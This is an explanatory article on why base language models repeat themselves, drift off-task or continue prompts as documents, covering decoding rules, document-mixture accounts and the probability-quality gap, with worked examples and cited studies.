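# Why base language models ramble, repeat themselves and drift off-task

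## What a base model is and how text is drawn from it

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in existing documents. Developers build chat assistants by training such a model further. A base model can continue the opening of a news report in fluent prose, but when given a request, it may continue the request as though it were part of a document, get stuck repeating itself, or start sensibly and then drift off-task. Researchers have offered explanations involving the training documents, the model's prediction errors, and the procedure that turns its probabilities into words.

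### Tokens and probabilities

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens of thousands of entries. In English, most tokens are roughly a word long. Text in other languages often has more tokens per word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

At each step the model takes the tokens so far, called the context, and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

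P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". This factorisation is exact for any distribution over texts, so a model that predicts the next token is also a model of entire documents, even though it computes only one token at a time.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the log loss, which is the average of −log P(true next token) over the training text. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a true token that the model gave probability 0.5, and 3.00 for one that it gave 0.05. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so it doesn't reward a text for being accurate or for doing what somebody wanted. Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that high probability means "typical, not correct".

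Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss, and it is easier to interpret. A model that spread its probability evenly over twelve candidates at every step, always including the right one, would have a perplexity of 12. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar perplexity, 12.38, for GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI base model, on human-written web text.

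Entropy, a related quantity, measures how spread out the model's distribution is at a given step, using the formula −Σ p log p over the vocabulary. It should be low after "The capital of France is" and high after "The story begins with". Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, not on the true next token, so one can track it step by step while the model generates new text.

The context window is the maximum number of preceding tokens that can affect a prediction. It may be a few thousand tokens or, in large recent models, hundreds of thousands. The model's parameters are frozen during generation (Millière, 2023, *The Alignment Problem in Context*), so only the context changes from one step to the next, and it fills up with the model's own output.

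Developers join their training documents into one long stream with an end-of-document token between them, and the model learns to predict that token like any other. Generation stops when the model produces it. Otherwise the text runs on to whatever limit the user has set, which was 200 tokens in the experiments of Holtzman and colleagues. The token marks the end of a document, not the completion of a task, so nothing makes a base model stop after a good one-line answer unless documents of that kind tend to end there.

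### From a distribution to a text

At each step, the model outputs the whole distribution. Aboulalaâ calls picking a token from it "a separate decision problem", and the procedure for doing so is called a decoding rule. The person running the model chooses the rule, and the same model can produce very different text under different rules.

In an invented example, the context is "The train was late because of the" and only four next tokens are possible: "snow" with probability 0.50, "strike" with 0.30, "fog" with 0.15 and "king" with 0.05. The entropy of this distribution is 1.14 (again with natural logarithms), about the same as for three equally likely tokens.

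Greedy decoding always takes the single most probable token. Here that is "snow", on every run.

Beam search looks for a text that is probable as a whole. At each step it extends the b most probable partial texts by every possible token, then keeps the b most probable results. With b = 2, it first keeps "snow" and "strike". Suppose the most likely token after "snow" is a full stop, with probability 0.30, while a full stop after "strike" has probability 0.60. Beam search then ranks "strike." first, because its probability is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, against 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 for "snow.". Greedy decoding cannot find "strike." because it kept only "snow" at the previous step. Beam search does well in tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the right output.

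Pure sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's unaltered probabilities. In a hundred runs, "snow" should come up about fifty times and "king" about five. Each draw uses the probabilities given everything drawn before it, so the finished text is an exact random draw from the model's distribution over whole texts. None of the other rules described here has that property, which makes pure sampling the natural choice for studying the model itself, regardless of the quality of the prose.

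Temperature reshapes the distribution before the draw. The network first computes a raw score z for each token, called a logit, and the probabilities come from exponentiating these scores and rescaling them to sum to one. With a temperature T, the formula becomes:

P_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. In the train example it gives:

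| Next token | T = 1 (unaltered) | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| strike | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| fog | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| king | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

As T approaches zero, the rule turns into greedy decoding, and as T grows, the four tokens approach equal probability. The token "king" keeps some probability at any temperature above zero, but nucleus sampling and other rules that cut off unlikely tokens remove it.

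An example from Holtzman and colleagues shows how much the choice of decoding method matters. They gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a mock news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a beam width of 32 produced one ordinary clause and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Pure sampling from the same model produced a muddled passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor talking to Sky News.

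### Base models and assistants

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a modern model into four stages. The first, pretraining, produces the base model by training it to predict the next token over an enormous corpus. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which a judge has chosen one and rejected the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

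Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in an earlier draft of the same textbook that instruction tuning keeps next-token prediction and the same loss, and costs a small fraction of what pretraining does. The training documents are different. In the new corpus a response always follows a request, so the model learns to give responses a high probability after requests. Developers usually also add a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model has no such template, so when *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, it had to prompt the base version with plain text to complete.

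*The Grounding Gap* (2026), a comparison of how people and models describe abstract concepts, asked base models to list four properties of a concept. With one worked example in the prompt, more than half of the outputs could not be read as four properties. With three examples, two base models gave usable outputs, but the 12- and 27-billion-parameter base versions of Google's Gemma 3 still did not produce reliably readable lists.

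Today's assistants have all had this further training, and the base versions of the leading models are generally not available to the public. *The Grounding Gap* could not obtain any for the frontier models it studied. Other developers still release base models. Liquid AI offers a small one, LFM2.5-2.6B-Base, as a starting point for fine-tuning. inclusionAI has published Ling-2.6-1T-base, which has a trillion parameters. The sample code on its model card uses greedy decoding and gives the base model a direct request to explain the difference between two kinds of attention. Researchers use such releases to find out what the later stages of training change. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation in language models, compared 21 published models from seven families, including one base version from each.

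### Three failures and a test

Suppose a user gives a base model the prompt "Explain in two sentences why the sky is blue." The three outputs below are invented examples, one each of rambling, repetition and drifting off-task.

Off-task continuation is output that plausibly continues the prompt as a document but does not do what the user asked:

> Explain in two sentences why sunsets are red. Each answer is worth five marks. Do not write in the margin.

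There is nothing wrong with this as text. It is a believable piece of an exam paper, and it stays on one subject throughout.

Repetition is the failure in which the model reproduces the same span again and again, often until the length limit:

> The sky is blue because air scatters blue light. This is because air scatters blue light. This is because air scatters blue light. This is because air scatters blue light. This is because

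Here the model did start on the task. Measuring repetition requires a stricter definition. Holtzman and colleagues count a text as repetitive when it ends with a phrase of at least two tokens that occurs at least three times in a row.

Loss of thread is output whose neighbouring sentences connect while the whole goes nowhere:

> Air scatters blue light more than red, which is why painters prize a north window. The north window of the customs house looked over the harbour, where ferry fares had doubled since the spring.

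Holtzman and colleagues use "degeneration" for generated text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. The term covers the second and third outputs but not the exam paper, which is neither incoherent nor repetitive.

These failures can have different causes, and the same failure may have different causes under different decoding rules. A useful way to separate them is to ask whether a perfect model of human text, one whose probabilities match the actual frequencies of human writing, would also fail when decoded the same way. If it would, better prediction cannot fix the failure, and the cause must be what the prompt leaves open, the documents, or the decoding rule. If it would not, the cause is the model's errors, and the decoding rule at most exposes them.

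The words "decoded the same way" are essential because how often even a perfect model loops depends on the decoding method. Under pure sampling, its continuations of a prompt would be distributed exactly as human continuations are, so it would loop about as often as people do. By the measure above, 0.28 per cent of the human passages in Holtzman and colleagues' data end in a loop. This match with human text is not guaranteed under greedy decoding or beam search, because the most probable text need not resemble typical text. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even with no modelling error, a model's single most probable output can be degenerate while its samples are almost always good.

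The paper also describes the opposite case. In it, a typist copies hundred-word stories from a large set of good ones, all equally likely, and misspells each word with probability 1/10. Pure sampling from a perfect model of the typed stories produces ten misspellings per story on average, and only about one story in 38,000 has none (0.9 to the hundredth power; the paper prints 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which appears to be a slip). Yet the model's most probable story has no misspellings, since each word is more likely to be right than wrong. So sampling, too, can fail with a perfect model if the documents themselves are faulty.

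Nobody can run this test directly, because nobody has a perfect model. Aboulalaâ notes that a given network generally cannot represent the true distribution of human text, so even unlimited data would lead only to the nearest distribution it can represent. The test also becomes hard to apply once a model has written something that no person would have written, because there are no human continuations to compare with and it is unclear what a perfect model should predict next.

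## Continuing a document instead of doing a task

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) includes an example from GPT-3, the company's base model at the time. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", then similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. In human documents, a line that reads like an item on a list of writing prompts often has another after it.

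*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the objective of predicting the next token of a web page "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following the user's instructions. One could go further and say that off-task continuation is correct behaviour under the training objective. If so, even a perfect model of human text would do it when decoded by pure sampling.

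### The next text as a mixture

Suppose every training document belongs to some kind d, such as exam sheet, forum thread or FAQ page. Let x be the prompt and y a possible continuation. The law of total probability then gives:

P(y | x) = Σ_d P(d | x) × P(y | x, d)

Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

P(d | x) = P(x | d) × P(d) / Σ_d′ P(x | d′) × P(d′)

Here P(d) is how common documents of kind d are, and P(x | d) is how likely a document of that kind is to open with the prompt. Both equations are identities that hold for human text however one sorts the documents, so a perfect model has to reproduce the sum even if nothing inside the network corresponds to a "kind". The sum has no term for what the user wants, so the user's wishes matter only insofar as the prompt raises the probability of documents that would satisfy them.

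A prompt containing only the question "What is the capital of Australia?" could be the start of several kinds of document. In this example, which uses invented numbers, it opens an exam sheet with probability 0.45, a forum thread with probability 0.35 and an FAQ with probability 0.20. An answer comes next in 2 per cent of the exam sheets, where the next line is usually another question, in 30 per cent of the threads, where posters tend to go on explaining themselves, and in 90 per cent of the FAQs. The overall chance that an answer comes next is 0.45 × 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.90, or about 0.29. A model that matched these probabilities exactly would therefore continue with something other than an answer in about seven runs in ten.

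Now suppose the user adds "Answer:", and that this word follows the question in 10 per cent of exam sheets (with a blank to fill in), 1 per cent of threads and 40 per cent of FAQs. Multiplying the old weights by these figures and rescaling gives 0.35, 0.03 and 0.62. If an answer then follows "Answer:" with probability 0.10 in exam sheets, 0.80 in threads and 0.98 in FAQs, the overall chance of getting one rises to 0.67.

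Finally, the user puts a solved pair in front, asking for the capital of France and answering Paris. Suppose such a pair is 50 times rarer in exam sheets, and 10 times rarer in threads, than in FAQs. The FAQ now has nearly all the weight.

| | Question alone | With "Answer:" | With a solved pair and "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam sheet | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Forum thread | 0.35 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
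| FAQ | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Chance that an answer comes next | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Both additions only change which documents the prompt could plausibly have come from. They contain no information about Australia. On this account, few-shot prompting, the practice of placing a few worked examples in the prompt, gets much of its effect in the same way.

The mixture also implies that the same prompt should sometimes work and sometimes fail. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 about the purpose of a list called C in a short piece of code, and the output they print is four multiple-choice options. They report that GPT-3 answers the question about half the time.

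### More questions, both speakers and no ending

Each token the model generates becomes part of the context and again changes how likely each kind of document is. If the first new line is a second exam question, the text is more likely to be an exam sheet, which makes a third question more likely too. That would explain why the moon-landing output stayed a list. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments in French, none of them about a frog.

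Base models also treat dialogue as a document to continue. A transcript contains both speakers' words, and nothing in a plain-text prompt reserves one speaker's part for the user, so the model may write both. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 wrote another question about socks, answered it, and continued with a series of questions and answers about the awakened mind.

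The model fails to stop for the same reason. FAQs rarely have only one entry, so the solved pair that raised the chance of an answer to 0.97 also makes another question very likely after the answer. A better prompt can't easily fix this, because the evidence that gets the model to answer is also evidence that more questions are coming. Builders of dialogue systems usually deal with it outside the model, using software that alternates the model's text with the user's and strips out cues such as the speaker's name, as Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*.

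The idea that the model is continuing a document explains the form of these outputs better than their content. The four options in the code example are that C stores the value of C[0], of C[1] and so on. None mentions the binomial coefficients that the code computes, though a competent examiner would have included the right answer. Asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3 replied directly and on topic, but it said that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. An error in the model is a simpler explanation for this than imitation of a joke that may exist on the web. Ouyang and colleagues chose their prompts to illustrate particular behaviours, though they did not select among the outputs, so the examples show that GPT-3 could behave in these ways but not how often it did.

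A small test in the blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24* (2025) shows more clearly that a model can keep a document's form without supplying useful content. The developer's prompt introduced a transcript between a user and a very intelligent, helpful bot. It ended with the user asking for a synonym for "bright" and the bot's turn left open. All four sizes of GPT-2, run with greedy decoding, continued the transcript, but none gave a usable answer. The smallest produced only empty turns for both speakers. The next gave "bright" as a synonym for "bright", then repeated that line as the user's turn. The third replied with an emoticon, then generated another user turn asking again. The largest filled both speakers' turns with question marks.

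Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a 2025 model with fewer parameters than the two larger GPT-2s, did better. It attempted an answer, offering "brightness" as a synonym for "illumination", but then wrote the user's next turn, repeating the question. When then asked for the opposite of "complicated", it answered "simple" and invented a third question.

All five models wrote the user's lines, as the document account predicts for both good and bad models. But the account does not predict GPT-2's empty replies. A real transcript with that introduction would normally contain useful replies, so the models' errors or greedy decoding must have caused the empty ones. The test used only one opening and a few dozen tokens from each model, which is too little to show how much either contributed.

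### Simulators and inference over documents

*Simulators* (Janus, 2022), an essay on the Alignment Forum, builds a general account of base models on document continuation. It compares the trained model to the laws of physics, which govern students whether they pass or fail a test. A student's failure doesn't show that the laws are deficient. Janus calls the model a simulator, and the characters and other processes in its text simulacra. Given a question, the model may answer it or may "simply elaborate on the prompt without answering any question".

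A bad answer therefore shows only how the model continued one prompt, and the same model might do much better with another. Janus also makes clear that the model isn't limited to a fixed list of document types. Most prompts that produce coherent text never occurred in the training data, so the model has to combine familiar patterns into new documents.

Shanahan and colleagues use the same vocabulary and give the example of a game of twenty questions in which a dialogue agent has to think of an object. The agent gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever settling on an object, so if the player gives up and regenerates the last reply, the agent may name a different object that fits just as well. They describe the agent as a superposition of simulacra, meaning a probability distribution over characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. This is the same idea as P(d | x), with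 characters in place of documents. Not settling on one possibility may also be part of why long samples drift off topic.

The simulator view describes the objective of training, and Janus applies it to GPT only to the extent that the model has learned that objective. The view gives no way to calculate when a prompt will succeed. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) had already worked that out for a simplified case in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to know how a model can learn a task from examples in its prompt when it was never trained to do so. In their example, the prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and ends with "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 ranks "Polish" as the most likely continuation.

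In their model, every document has a hidden concept θ, such as "encyclopedia biography", which governs how one token leads to another. The probability of a continuation is the mixture above with θ in place of d. The difficulty is that a list of strangers is not a biography. A biography moves from name to nationality to occupation and doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable even under the right concept, θ*. What matters is whether it is still more improbable under the others. With n examples in the prompt, the weight of a wrong concept relative to θ* changes by a factor of exp(n × r), where

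r = (1/n) × log [P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*)]

If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. In the Australia example, one solved pair divided the exam sheet's weight relative to the FAQ by 50, and a second, equally informative pair would bring the factor to 2,500.

Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top prediction converges on the best available one if each example carries enough information. They measure this information by adding up, token by token, how far the predictions under θ diverge from those under θ*. The total must exceed a fixed allowance for the unnatural joins between examples. Longer examples help because they contain more tokens for the same number of joins.

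They then trained small networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Extra examples didn't help when the training text came from a single concept, when it had random transitions, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. So in this setting, the examples in a prompt help the model select among concepts it has already learned, but can't teach it a new one.

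Real language models may not do this exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence from the same year that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Roughly, the property means that a prediction should not drift, on average, as the learner takes in further examples drawn from its own predictions. This evidence counts against the idea that a trained network carries out Bayesian inference. It doesn't affect the mixture formula, which describes the text the network is trained to predict, but a real model's weights may be off.

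### Base models that answer, and base models that refuse

Many base models stay on task, even though their training objective can call for off-task continuation. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without a template, and had another model judge whether each output tried to answer the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every time. The Llama and DeepSeek models tried more often when a template introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base tried to answer least often, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model".

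Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks with the bare question and 0.0 with the assistant template. Its developers had included question-and-answer pairs from chat-model data in pretraining, and Liu and colleagues suspect that each question there was followed directly by its answer. If so, the bare question already looks like the start of a familiar kind of document, and adding the template makes it look less like one.

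Base models also refuse requests. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refuse about half of a set of plainly harmful requests, while their chat versions refuse about nine in ten. The requests come in a chat-like format, which suggests a document in which somebody replies. Chatbot transcripts in the training data could explain the refusals of the two newer models, but the web text used for LLaMA 1 predates ChatGPT. Its refusals are short and lack the moral explanations typical of its chat version. People refused each other's requests in writing long before chatbots existed, so a refusal is a plausible continuation even for a model trained without chatbot transcripts.

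These cases are compatible with the document account but support it only weakly, because one can imagine training documents that would explain anything a base model writes. Testing the account requires evidence about the actual training documents.

### Instruction data in the pretraining corpus

Such evidence has become more important because pretraining no longer uses only text written by people. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) lists synthetic datasets among the usual pretraining data. It also notes that some developers end pretraining with "mid-training" on a smaller, more specialised selection of data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively "clean" base model, because newer ones such as Llama and Mistral might have been trained on the output of other language models.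 A base model may therefore have been trained on many examples of requests being answered.

Stray chatbot text on the web does not seem enough to make a model act as an assistant by default. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in training corpora. It never occurs in the Pile, an older corpus of 383 billion tokens, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer corpus that contains assistant transcripts. In the instruction-tuning data for OLMo 2, an openly documented model, it occurs about 2,664 times per billion. Šekrst had expected the newer web text to teach the base model to speak as an AI, but that prediction failed. The OLMo 2 base model mentioned AI systems in the third person in 29 per cent of its continuations, but spoke as one in only 0.8 per cent of its replies to a plain question. Three quarters of its first-person AI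 statements came when the prompt was a story about a chatbot.

This is what we would expect from a mixture in which assistant transcripts are rare. The model can write the assistant character, but it gives that character little weight when the prompt is a plain question. The study used a one-billion-parameter model and looked at how models describe themselves, so it doesn't show how much web transcripts help with ordinary requests.

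Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, went further and changed the documents. They used Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is public. In its mid-training data, 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by other models, begin with "Okay". When they started the base model's response with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a version trained with reinforcement learning.

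Wang and colleagues then retrained the model from an intermediate checkpoint on edited data. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout, responses that began with "Chicken" reached 37.2 per cent accuracy, against 2.4 per cent after the same training on unedited data. The model trained on unedited data had interpreted the word literally, and in one case it invented a problem about chicken nuggets. They also produced off-task continuation on purpose by changing which documents "Okay" appeared in, using "Okay," to replace the label "Question:" in short question-and-answer documents. Responses that began with "Okay" then posed a new question instead of solving the one in the prompt, and accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent.

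Their results also suggest that later training mostly changes which kind of text the model starts, and has much less effect on how it continues. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65, but after the first two tokens the base and trained models made similar predictions from the same preceding text. In 2022, OpenAI had similarly described instruction tuning as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, using less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining. Wang and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and code, but they report that different openings also lead base models to refuse or comply with requests, in line with different types of training data.

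A base model that has practised with questions and answers may still be unable to handle a chat template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produces gibberish when the prompt contains the template's special markers, although a smaller model in the same family handled a transcript in plain words. The behaviour of tuned models also depends on the template. When Šekrst gave the finished OLMo 2 assistant plain text without the template, the share of continuations in which the model spoke as an AI fell from 33.8 to 5.2 per cent.

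## Why the most probable text is poor text

A base model gives every possible text a probability, so one might expect to get its best writing by looking for the most probable text. Greedy decoding and beam search are both ways of looking for it. The reasoning behind them has four steps:

1. A good model gives good text high probability, because it has learned from human writing.
2. So the better of two texts is usually the more probable one.
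3. So the most probable text of all is the best.
4. Greedy decoding and beam search find this text, or one nearly as probable.

The first step is largely right. GPT-2 Large's perplexity of 12.38 on human web text corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.08 per token, whereas an even spread over its vocabulary would give each token about 0.00002. The second step works for telling fluent prose from incoherent text, but it fails for the most probable text. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) reports that quality rises with probability only up to a point and then falls.

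The third step doesn't follow even if the model is perfect. Training raises the total probability of human text, but that total is spread over an enormous number of texts. Each one may have very little, and a text that nobody would write can have more than any of them.

### A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and somebody flips it 100 times. A perfect model gives heads a probability of 0.6 on every flip, so greedy decoding produces 100 heads in a row. This is indeed the most probable sequence:

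P(all heads) = 0.6¹⁰⁰ ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻²³

P(one particular sequence with 60 heads) = 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰ ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰

When a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time is flipped 100 times, all heads is about 11 million times likelier than any particular sequence with 60 heads. But about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have 60 heads, and together they have a probability of about 8 per cent. About 97 per cent of runs have between 50 and 70 heads, and a run of all heads will practically never happen.

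Suppose a model knows the exact odds of a coin biased toward heads. Heads is the best guess on each flip, so greedy decoding produces all heads. This is the most probable sequence, but over many flips it looks nothing like the coin's usual output. So even when the model has no errors, the most probable sequence can be untypical. The same should hold for text. Writers often use the most predictable word, but a passage that used it every time would be very unusual.

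Somebody who wins a prize only for predicting the exact sequence should bet on all heads. Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that, similarly, choosing the most probable translation is the best policy if only an exact match with the reference counts. But readers don't judge text by whether it exactly matches a reference.

### GPT-2 under greedy decoding and beam search

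Holtzman and colleagues measured how maximisation affects the text a model generates. They prompted GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, with openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents outside its training data. They generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding rule, computed their perplexity under the same model, and counted how many ended in a loop.

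| Text | Perplexity | Average probability per token | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.08 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.67 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.68 | 28.94% |

At these averages, a human passage of 200 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁹ and a greedy one about 10⁻³⁵, so the model assigns far more probability to its own loops than to human writing. Each repetition of a phrase also makes the next one more probable, which helps keep a loop's perplexity low.

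Beam search loops less often than greedy decoding, but the improvement is smaller than it seems. Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams produce shorter texts, which have less room for loops, but the number of distinct three-token sequences stays very low. When they gave the unicorn story to GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL with a beam width of 64 or more, both models stopped before writing anything.

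Every added token multiplies the probability of the text by a number below one, so a longer text is always less probable than its own beginning. A text that ends immediately contains only one improbable token, the end-of-document token.

### Exact search and the empty translation

Beam search can miss the most probable text, so its output may not be that text. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Adding words can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a model trained to translate into German. BLEU, the quality score in the table, measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

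| Search method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, including almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were still less than half as long. They concluded that such models need "just the right amount of beam search errors" to work.

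A model's most probable output can be an empty one. Yoshida and colleagues gave a Chinese–English model a headline about a bomb that killed four people at a Thai tourist site. The model's probability for an empty translation was about 1 in 2,700. Its best twelve-token translation was fluent and mostly accurate, but had a probability of only about 1 in 15,000. Sampling from the model would almost always produce some text, but the model spreads its probability over so many possible translations that none is as probable as the empty one.

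Eikema and Aziz confirmed that empty translations are rare in samples. They drew 1,000 translations of each test sentence from models for six language directions. For at least two thirds of the sentences in every test set, none of the 1,000 was empty. The remaining sentences had only 1.2 empty translations each on average. The samples also resembled human translations more closely than beam search's output did in length and, in most cases, in word use. However, a single sample was on average a worse translation than beam search's output.

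Base models have the same problem. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a base model, to each of 1,000 instructions. That response was empty for 70.7 per cent of the instructions. Most of the others were factual questions with a single answer. The share of empty responses fell to 16 and 7.7 per cent in two versions of the model trained further on instructions and full responses.

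### Search error, model error and avoiding the obvious

Search errors are common. *Reflection-Window Decoding* (2025) reports that greedy decoding regularly produces less probable text than beam search, even after a few tokens. Beam search may also miss excellent texts that are more probable than its output, in which case the fault would lie with the search and not with maximisation. Holtzman and colleagues argue that the missed texts can't be human text, because human text is much less probable than beam search's output. That leaves open the possibility of good text unlike anything in their human sample.

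The better evidence against this defence is that a more thorough search makes the output worse. In Shaham and Levy (2021), *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, the BLEU score for English–French translation falls from 40.8 at a beam width of 4 to 32.2 at 160 and 11.8 at 320. Exact search, which always finds the most probable output, mostly returns empty translations. At least in translation, search errors improve the output by keeping the search from finding the most probable text.

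Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model instead. Translators don't leave sentences blank, so a probability of 1 in 2,700 for an empty translation looks too high. In line with this, a stronger translation model in their study gave the highest probability to the empty output for only 25.8 per cent of sentences.

But even a perfect model can have a bad most probable output, and Yoshida and colleagues calculate how little noise in the training data can cause this. Suppose a scientific paper could have any of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely good abstracts, but with probability ε one of ten bad texts appears instead. Each good abstract then has a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰, and each bad text has a probability of ε/10. The bad texts become the most probable outputs when ε exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If there are only 20 good outputs, as there might be when translating a short sentence, ε has to exceed 1/3.

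No large collection of documents is clean enough to meet the first of these limits. A model error of the same size would have the same effect, and the studies of empty outputs don't separate the two causes. Either fault can change which text is most probable, even when it is far too small to affect the log loss or show up in samples. Better models would fix this only if the probability of a blank fell as fast as the number of good texts grows with length, which is exponentially. Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of a blank falls much more slowly in their translation model.

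They also restricted exact search to translations or stories of a fixed length, up to twelve tokens, which ruled out blank outputs. The most probable ones were nearly always fluent once the length allowed a full sentence. So highly probable text can be good, at least when it is short.

Holtzman and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. People avoid stating the obvious, so human text should always be less predictable than it could be. The researchers therefore doubt that training larger models on the same objective would solve the problem.

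The coin example weakens part of this argument. The biased coin's ordinary sequences are millions of times less probable than all heads, even though nobody chooses the flips to be informative. Any process with enough variety behaves like this, so the low probability of human text is not evidence for Grice's principle that speakers try to be informative. The principle may better explain why readers dislike very probable text, which tells them little they couldn't have guessed.

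Meister, Wiher and colleagues made this idea testable. They measure the information in a text as −log P(text) and propose that text seems human when its information is close to the average for random samples from the model. This average is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole texts. For 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the entropy is 67.3 (using natural logarithms). Any sequence with 60 heads contains exactly that much information, while all heads contains 51.1.

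In a test of the proposal, people rated stories that a version of GPT-2, fine-tuned for the purpose, generated under several decoding rules. Human stories and the best-rated generated ones had information close to the model's entropy, while the worst-rated ones tended to have much less. This fits the hypothesis, but decoding rules that produce very probable text also produce repetition, so readers may have disliked the repetition rather than the low information itself.

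Beam search may work in translation because it favors sentences that spread information evenly. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, start from the hypothesis that speakers prefer to spread information this way. An empty translation has all its information in one very surprising token at the start, which a narrow beam discards immediately. Meister et al. prove that greedy decoding and beam search are equivalent to an exact search with a very large penalty on surprising steps, and find that translations with more evenly spread information get higher BLEU scores.

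Text stuck in a loop is extremely even in its predictability, since almost every token is nearly certain, so evenness can't be what makes open-ended text good. In Holtzman and colleagues' comparison, human text moves back and forth between predictable and surprising tokens. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) allows for this by proposing that each word should carry about as much information as expected at that point. But once the text is in a loop, the expected information is close to zero, so a repeated word can also meet this condition.

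### Why translation suffers less

The source sentence largely determines its translation, so fewer outputs are acceptable and each gets a larger share of the probability. It therefore takes more noise or model error to make a bad output more probable than the acceptable ones. The contrast between 20 translations and 2¹⁰⁰ abstracts is an extreme case. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) extends the comparison to grammar correction, which leaves even less choice than translation and suits maximisation better.

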